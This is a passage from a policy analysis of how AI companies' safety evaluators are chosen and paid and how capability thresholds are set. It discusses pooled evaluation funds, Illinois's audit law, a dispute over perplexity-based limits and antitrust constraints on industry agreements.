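In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies spent $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would switch to evaluating a different company after a set period.

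In the invented case, the evaluator would no longer need the company to renew its contract, because the fund would assign its next job. This arrangement is closest to the reform in Gujarat, but without random rechecks it would include only part of that reform.

The fund would have conflicts of its own. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, should set it up and provide its initial funding. If the companies could also influence who ran the fund, evaluators would have a reason to please all of them. Koivula and Tlaie would give civil society a say in how the nonprofit runs the fund. A law that fixed each company's contribution would protect the fund better, because no company could threaten to stop paying, and companies that expected bad verdicts couldn't stay out.

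Companies have not yet set up such a fund, although Anthropic conceded that pooled or government money would be better than its own arrangement with Accenture. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar body that would also accredit evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has said its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when to use them.

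### Contracts that a bad verdict cannot end

A company could instead sign a contract for several years and give up the right to end it because of the evaluator's findings. The Forum's letter similarly calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after they reach unflattering conclusions, but it does not specify how to provide it.

If the evaluator in the invented case were in the first year of a five-year contract, its managers would have little reason to worry about the $600,000. In the fifth year they would face the same choice as before, and a company could time a contract to end just before an important launch. A non-renewable contract would solve this, but the evaluator would have to leave just when it understood the company best. The evaluator might also hope for work from the company's rivals, who could prefer one known for being easy to deal with.

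The company could also honour the contract and still punish the evaluator by answering questions slowly, sending documents late or assigning its least helpful staff. Koivula and Tlaie propose adding a protected way for evaluators to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Without sanctions, the evaluator could only complain publicly.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are much shorter than this, so both evaluators will soon need OpenAI's goodwill if they want to continue.

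### Several evaluators at once

A company that hired three evaluators would find it hard to bury a warning, since any one of them might publish it. But the evaluators' decisions about whether to soften their verdicts would be related, because the same company would decide whether to renew all three contracts. Each would also fear standing out if it expected the others to be gentle. If their decisions were unrelated and each had a 50% chance of softening its verdict, the chance that all three would do so would be only 12.5%.

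To check one another, the evaluators would have to examine the same question. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators can do little of this because they work on largely different subjects. The Forum's letter asks companies to cover a range of risks and to let evaluators explain where they disagree, but a company could cover the range by assigning each evaluator a different risk, which would leave few disagreements to explain. In the invented case, at least two evaluators would need to measure how much the model helped novices and publish their results.

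As with credit ratings, competition could also make evaluators more lenient if the company picks them. Using several evaluators would therefore work better alongside a pooled fund than instead of one.

### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an American nonprofit, wants governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems. California's Senate Bill 813 was an early attempt to turn this idea into law. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its AI caused. The bill did not pass that year.

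A licensed verifier can lose its license for being too lenient, a risk the evaluator in the invented case doesn't face. Licensing also lets the state remove incompetent verifiers without testing every model itself. But if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers compete for customers, and the most lenient may attract the most. Legal protection would make this worse by making a certificate more valuable to developers. It might also make it harder for people harmed by a wrongly certified model to win compensation.

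The proposal depends on the state checking the verifiers' work, because the threat of losing a licence did little by itself in Gujarat. Rechecking an AI verifier's work would be difficult. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input to a model can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A verifier could blame a failed recheck on a change in the model, so the state would need saved copies of the exact model the verifier tested.

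### Insurers as judges

Inspection and insurance have long been connected. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to hire a strict evaluator. If an insurer hired the evaluator in the invented case, it would want to know that the figure was probably 2.0 and would care less about the company's launch date.

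However, an insurer cares only about the losses it has agreed to cover. In the earlier numerical model, declaring a crossing cost the company $200 million, while a missed crossing cost the company $1 billion and society $10 billion. If the chance of a crossing were 10%, an insurer that covered the company's loss would have to charge at least $100 million. The company would pay this and stay silent, because declaring would cost twice as much. If the law made the company liable for all $10 billion and required it to insure that amount, the premium would be at least $1 billion, and the company would do better to declare.

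Insurance therefore depends on strong liability law, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge. It also depends on insurers being able to pay, which Anthropic's warning to investors puts in doubt. Some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly. For now, insurers are better placed to judge common harms, such as faulty code or leaked data, because they can learn from past claims. They have no past claims to learn from for pandemics that AI helped to cause.

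### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require large AI developers to have third-party audits. DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only American AI law with such a requirement. California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). New York's lawmakers had first passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

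The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, defines a large developer by the same revenue and computing limits as California's Senate Bill 53. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety.

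This definition of independence has several gaps. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic may or may not count as a financial interest. The audit clause does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, require a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers, or forbid replacing an auditor after a bad report. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest, but a conflict is not disqualifying.

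Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law's obligations. One obligation is that the company follow its own safety framework, including how it assesses thresholds. The auditor can therefore check whether the company ran the tests it promised and applied its own rule, but the audit clause does not require the auditor to retest the model. In the invented case, an auditor could truthfully report that a company with a measured value of 1.9 had complied.

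The law could also apply to the figure through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a company had hidden a less favorable estimate could report a violation. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company could often defend a borderline judgment on those grounds.

The auditor sees unredacted documents, and its lead member must sign the report. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe the nature of each redaction where it can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials who suspect that a company has removed something important may therefore struggle to check.

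Other governments are at an earlier stage. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also raises the possibility of independent audits. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must get outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should qualify, and the Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on embedded evaluations. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

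### Practical objections

Strict rules about past jobs and shares would exclude some of the few people qualified to evaluate frontier AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating its safety. Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently left an AI company do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. This would keep the former employees' knowledge available, but a weak lead auditor could approve their findings without checking them.

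A pooled fund could also pay for more staff. If five companies gave $30 million each, and each staff member cost $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, the fund could support 300 people. That might double the number of people in the field, but training them would take years, and AI companies could still outbid the fund for the best evaluators.

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. Illinois lets them require auditors to work on site, limit their note-taking and sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. A pooled fund would make secrecy harder in one respect, because a company would have to admit people it had not chosen. If the company could reject evaluators without limit, it would in effect be choosing its own again. The fund could allow each company one refusal, on security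 grounds, and publish any refusal.

The fees would be small for the largest companies. A $50 million contribution equals what Anthropic earned in about six and a half hours during its third quarter of 2026. Delays would cost much more, since a level 2 audit takes months and companies often release new models faster than that. Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay by starting during training. Brundage and colleagues concede that smaller developers might decide not to launch at all, and this risk is a good reason for Illinois's revenue limit.

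The objection that auditors will check paperwork instead of danger is harder to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Illinois's audits could easily end up checking paperwork, because confirming that a company held a meeting is much easier than measuring whether a model helps novices. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors choose their own tests and examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

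They also recommend that auditors write down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This would cost almost nothing and would help even if the company still paid. The evaluator in the invented case could publish in advance how it would mark borderline answers, and commit to reporting a possible crossing if its range included 2. It would then have to break its own published rules to please the company.

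## Proposals to take threshold-setting away from individual companies

An honest evaluator who reports a ratio of 2.0 is still judging the model against the company's limit of 2. If the company raised the ratio at which stronger safeguards begin to 3, the same accurately reported result would be well below the threshold. Better ways of choosing and paying evaluators can't prevent this. Other proposals would have someone else write the threshold, or would make the threshold harder for the company to change.

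### What current law leaves to companies

California's Senate Bill 53 defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law leaves each large developer to decide in its own framework how capable a model must be before the company has to act. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* shows that the framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A standards body could therefore influence the developer's thresholds, but the company could probably comply by explaining why it had not adopted a particular standard.

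A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly described amendments to the bill that would require developers to disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds. Developers would still write the thresholds themselves.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The main difference from California is a new office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use this power to define thresholds more precisely, though a company might challenge that in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that, ahead of the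 act's effective date, New York cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

The EU goes further in choosing which dangers companies must consider. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice names four that every signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but because it signed the Code, it must still assess manipulation in Europe. However, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

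The Code also requires independent outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. An evaluator may find that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, but that finding is still judged against tiers the company set.

The table compares a company's obligations to the public or a regulator when it changes a threshold. The last row is a company's voluntary rule.

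| Rule | Notice | Explanation | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publication within 30 days of a material change | A justification | None |
| EU Code of Practice | New version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approval | A record of how and why the framework changed | None in advance |
| Anthropic's policy | Publication on or before the day the change takes effect | A record of the differences | None; the board approves after consulting the Trust |

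ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that California also requires a review at least once a year. But a company there could loosen a threshold, release a model under it and publish its reasons four weeks later. The European Commission can act against a company whose assessment it finds inadequate, though usually only after the company has made the change.

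### Thresholds written by a regulator or standards body

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together, and wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Anthropic supports something similar in its own policy, writing that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. The third parties would then both set the thresholds and judge whether they have been met.

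In the invented case, a regulator would have to specify the tasks, the tools available to the comparison group, the ratio and how to treat uncertainty. Suppose it ruled that a model had crossed the threshold unless the whole range of estimates was below 2. The evaluator's estimate of 2.0, with a range of 1.7 to 2.3, would then count as a crossing, and the company could not avoid this by rewriting its policy. The company could still supply a version of the model that performed badly, so the regulator would also need rules on access.

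A standards body could write and revise such a rule faster than a legislature. But it would need experts, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies. If those people filled its committees, the companies would regain much of their control, although each would have to persuade its rivals.

### Bans on listed capabilities

Congress could also write thresholds into law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems that already exist. In November, Casar said one priority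 for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

A ban would take the definition of forbidden traits away from companies, but someone would still have to determine whether a particular model had one. The ban would also give the company a stronger reason to deny that its model did. In the earlier numerical example, a missed crossing cost the company $1 billion. If declaring a crossing meant scrapping a model worth $2 billion, the company would lose less by staying silent, even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. A ban therefore needs outside testers, or a penalty for concealment that exceeds the model's value.

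Casar's narrower ban would need an especially careful definition. AI already does some of the research at the leading companies, so Congress would have to decide how much to allow. METR's estimates for Anthropic show how hard it would be to tell whether a company had exceeded that limit.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These subjects do not include a common capability threshold, though independent checks would be more useful if countries agreed on what to check for.

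At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, while AI companies promised to set their own. Most of the companies later published thresholds, but the governments did not agree on any shared thresholds at their next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

A binding international threshold would address the companies' argument that a foreign rival will go ahead if they stop. But governments have their own interests in where a threshold falls, and each would want to inspect the others' unreleased models while protecting its own. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president opposes robust regulation. The compact is therefore more likely to produce common rules on reporting incidents than a limit on capability. It could also delay national laws, since Burnham has indicated that international principles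 should come before a British AI bill.

### The dispute over perplexity

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for governments. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure such limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Suppose testers give it a new passage of four tokens, and it assigns the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, meaning the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers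 usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's real figures are in a similar range. The company measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

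On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty for violations.

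#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's reply, including scores on Anthropic's capability index, where higher means more capable.

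| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training, and a limit based on loss alone would have missed it.

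Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the figure by how they set up training and testing. This can happen even without bad intentions. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total probability of 1/64, but one divides it into four tokens and the other into six. The first has a loss of 1.04 per token and the second 0.69, although they predicted the passage equally well. Three OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. They are right, because testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

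Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was not enough.

The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which included "other measurements" that Pachocki did not specify.

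#### Whom each yardstick would favour

No public evidence shows that either company chose its measure to gain an advantage. A limit on pretraining would leave OpenAI free to keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which produced most of its gains between 2023 and late 2025. Without a correction for tokens, Anthropic would also look closer to the limit. But OpenAI's pretraining has recently improved quickly, so the limit might soon stop OpenAI as well. Pachocki also admitted that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

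Anthropic would prefer several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It calculates its capability index itself, which would give it some control over the result, and companies would take longer to agree on several measures than on one. But Anthropic has already determined that it met its own threshold for AI research, so a limit on that ability could bind Anthropic first. This makes its preference hard to explain by self-interest alone.

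Companies that are behind on the chosen measure also have an interest, because a limit lets them catch up while the leader waits. An outside organisation could reduce these conflicts by choosing and running the tests. One existing option is Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, on which Anthropic based its own version. But Epoch has some ties to the companies too, since OpenAI paid it to develop a mathematics test called FrontierMath.

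Companies could instead limit the computing power they use to improve their models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the work such a limit would cover. Because a company would have a reason to relabel this work as safety research, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but better algorithms would let companies improve their models without exceeding the limit.

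### Agreements between competitors and antitrust law

A shared limit could make companies more honest about their own models. When a company declares that its model has crossed a threshold, much of its loss may come from customers moving to rivals. If the rivals had to stop too, the company would lose less and could be willing to declare a crossing at a lower probability that one had occurred.

However, American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement not to build better products could violate it. Such agreements can also harm the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise use an agreed limit to save money on training while customers went without better models.

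A safety motive does not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could stop its members from bidding against each other on price because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But courts often allow competitors to agree on safety standards, so a narrow limit tied to a specific danger would have a better chance of being allowed than a general promise to slow down.

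The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Matching public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they discuss.

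Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce found in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies what the government was likely to challenge, but they would need an exemption from Congress to stop private customers from suing.

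The White House Accord does not provide an antitrust exemption. Mascellino reports that its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Altman has linked perplexity to that promise. But in a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that approval from officials did not protect competitors who had agreed to fix prices. Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, is for labs to adopt the limits individually. That may be legally safer, since a company can usually limit its own products without breaking antitrust law, but the company can also drop its limit when a rival moves ahead.

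If Congress or a regulator set the limit, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for AI safety laws that do not shield the leading companies from competition. A law with a public process would be slower, but smaller companies and customers could object before the limit took effect.

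### Making a company's own thresholds harder to change

Lawmakers could let companies keep setting their own thresholds but restrict when and how they revise them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make certain commitments in advance, and lawmakers could require the same of companies. A company would have to file the threshold, the test and the decision rule with a regulator before testing a model. It could still choose a lenient rule, but not after seeing the results.

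Medical research offers some evidence that such commitments matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of treatments for heart disease before and after researchers had to register their plans. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. The comparison was not randomised, and other practices changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

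A waiting period would deal with revisions made just before a release. For example, the old threshold could stay in force for 90 days after a company adopts a new one, and a model tested during that time would have to satisfy both. Companies could still tighten their policies immediately, and nobody would have to decide whether a revision that tightens some requirements and loosens others is tighter or looser overall. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so under this rule it would have had to meet the old standard as well or delay the release.

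A waiting period would not always change the verdict. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold a week before the cut-off for its August 2026 report, but its private estimate was just below 2 even under the old wording's comparison. The waiting period could also keep an unworkable threshold in force, so an outside body should be able to grant exceptions and publish its reasons.

Every change to a threshold could require that body's approval. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the choice of outside reviewers, so giving it a veto over threshold changes would be a small step. A regulator would be more independent, but might take months to understand a technical revision.

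Whistleblower protection would help outsiders learn why a company had changed a threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that Senate Bill 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents. They may report substantial dangers to public safety or violations of the law to the company, the state attorney general or federal regulators. A whistleblower is entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

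Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped a section that would have protected employees and contractors of frontier developers. These workers now have to rely on more general employment law.

California's protection also has gaps. A company can legally raise a threshold because a new model failed a test, as long as it publishes the change and an honest justification. An employee who sees this happen may therefore have no violation to report, but would have a stronger case if the published justification left out the failed test. The law also does not list private evaluators such as METR among the outsiders employees may report to, although an evaluator might be the first to understand what the change meant.

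### Whether outsiders know enough to write the rules

Companies can object that outsiders know too little about frontier models and that their rules will soon be out of date. The first objection has some force, because METR had employee-like access to Anthropic and still found much of the evidence ambiguous, and a legislator would know far less. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

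But the companies are responsible for some of this ignorance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and OpenAI did not publish its perplexity scores until November 2026. A regulator with the power to demand such evidence would know much more than outsiders do now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help a regulator even if companies never agreed on a common limit.

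The objection that thresholds become outdated is stronger against laws than against agencies. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. New York's office must produce an annual report from 2028 that includes any recommended updates to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Legislators would then have to act on those recommendations. An agency that could revise thresholds itself would be faster. In the EU, the Commission can already revise the amount of computing that brings a model under the AI Act's strictest rules.

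Companies know more, but their own thresholds have not lasted long either. Several of Anthropic's revisions corrected wording that its experts had written a few months earlier. An outside body would make similar mistakes, but it would have less reason to correct only those that made a threshold easier to cross.

How much outsiders need to know also depends on the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already use similar wording in their thresholds for helping novices with biological weapons, and mainly lack an agreed test and a number. A regulator could supply both now and revise them as tests improved. There is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so a fixed number for that threshold would probably be wrong within a year. For that capability, a regulator would do better to start by specifying what evidence companies must disclose, how they must treat uncertainty and who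 must approve a change.
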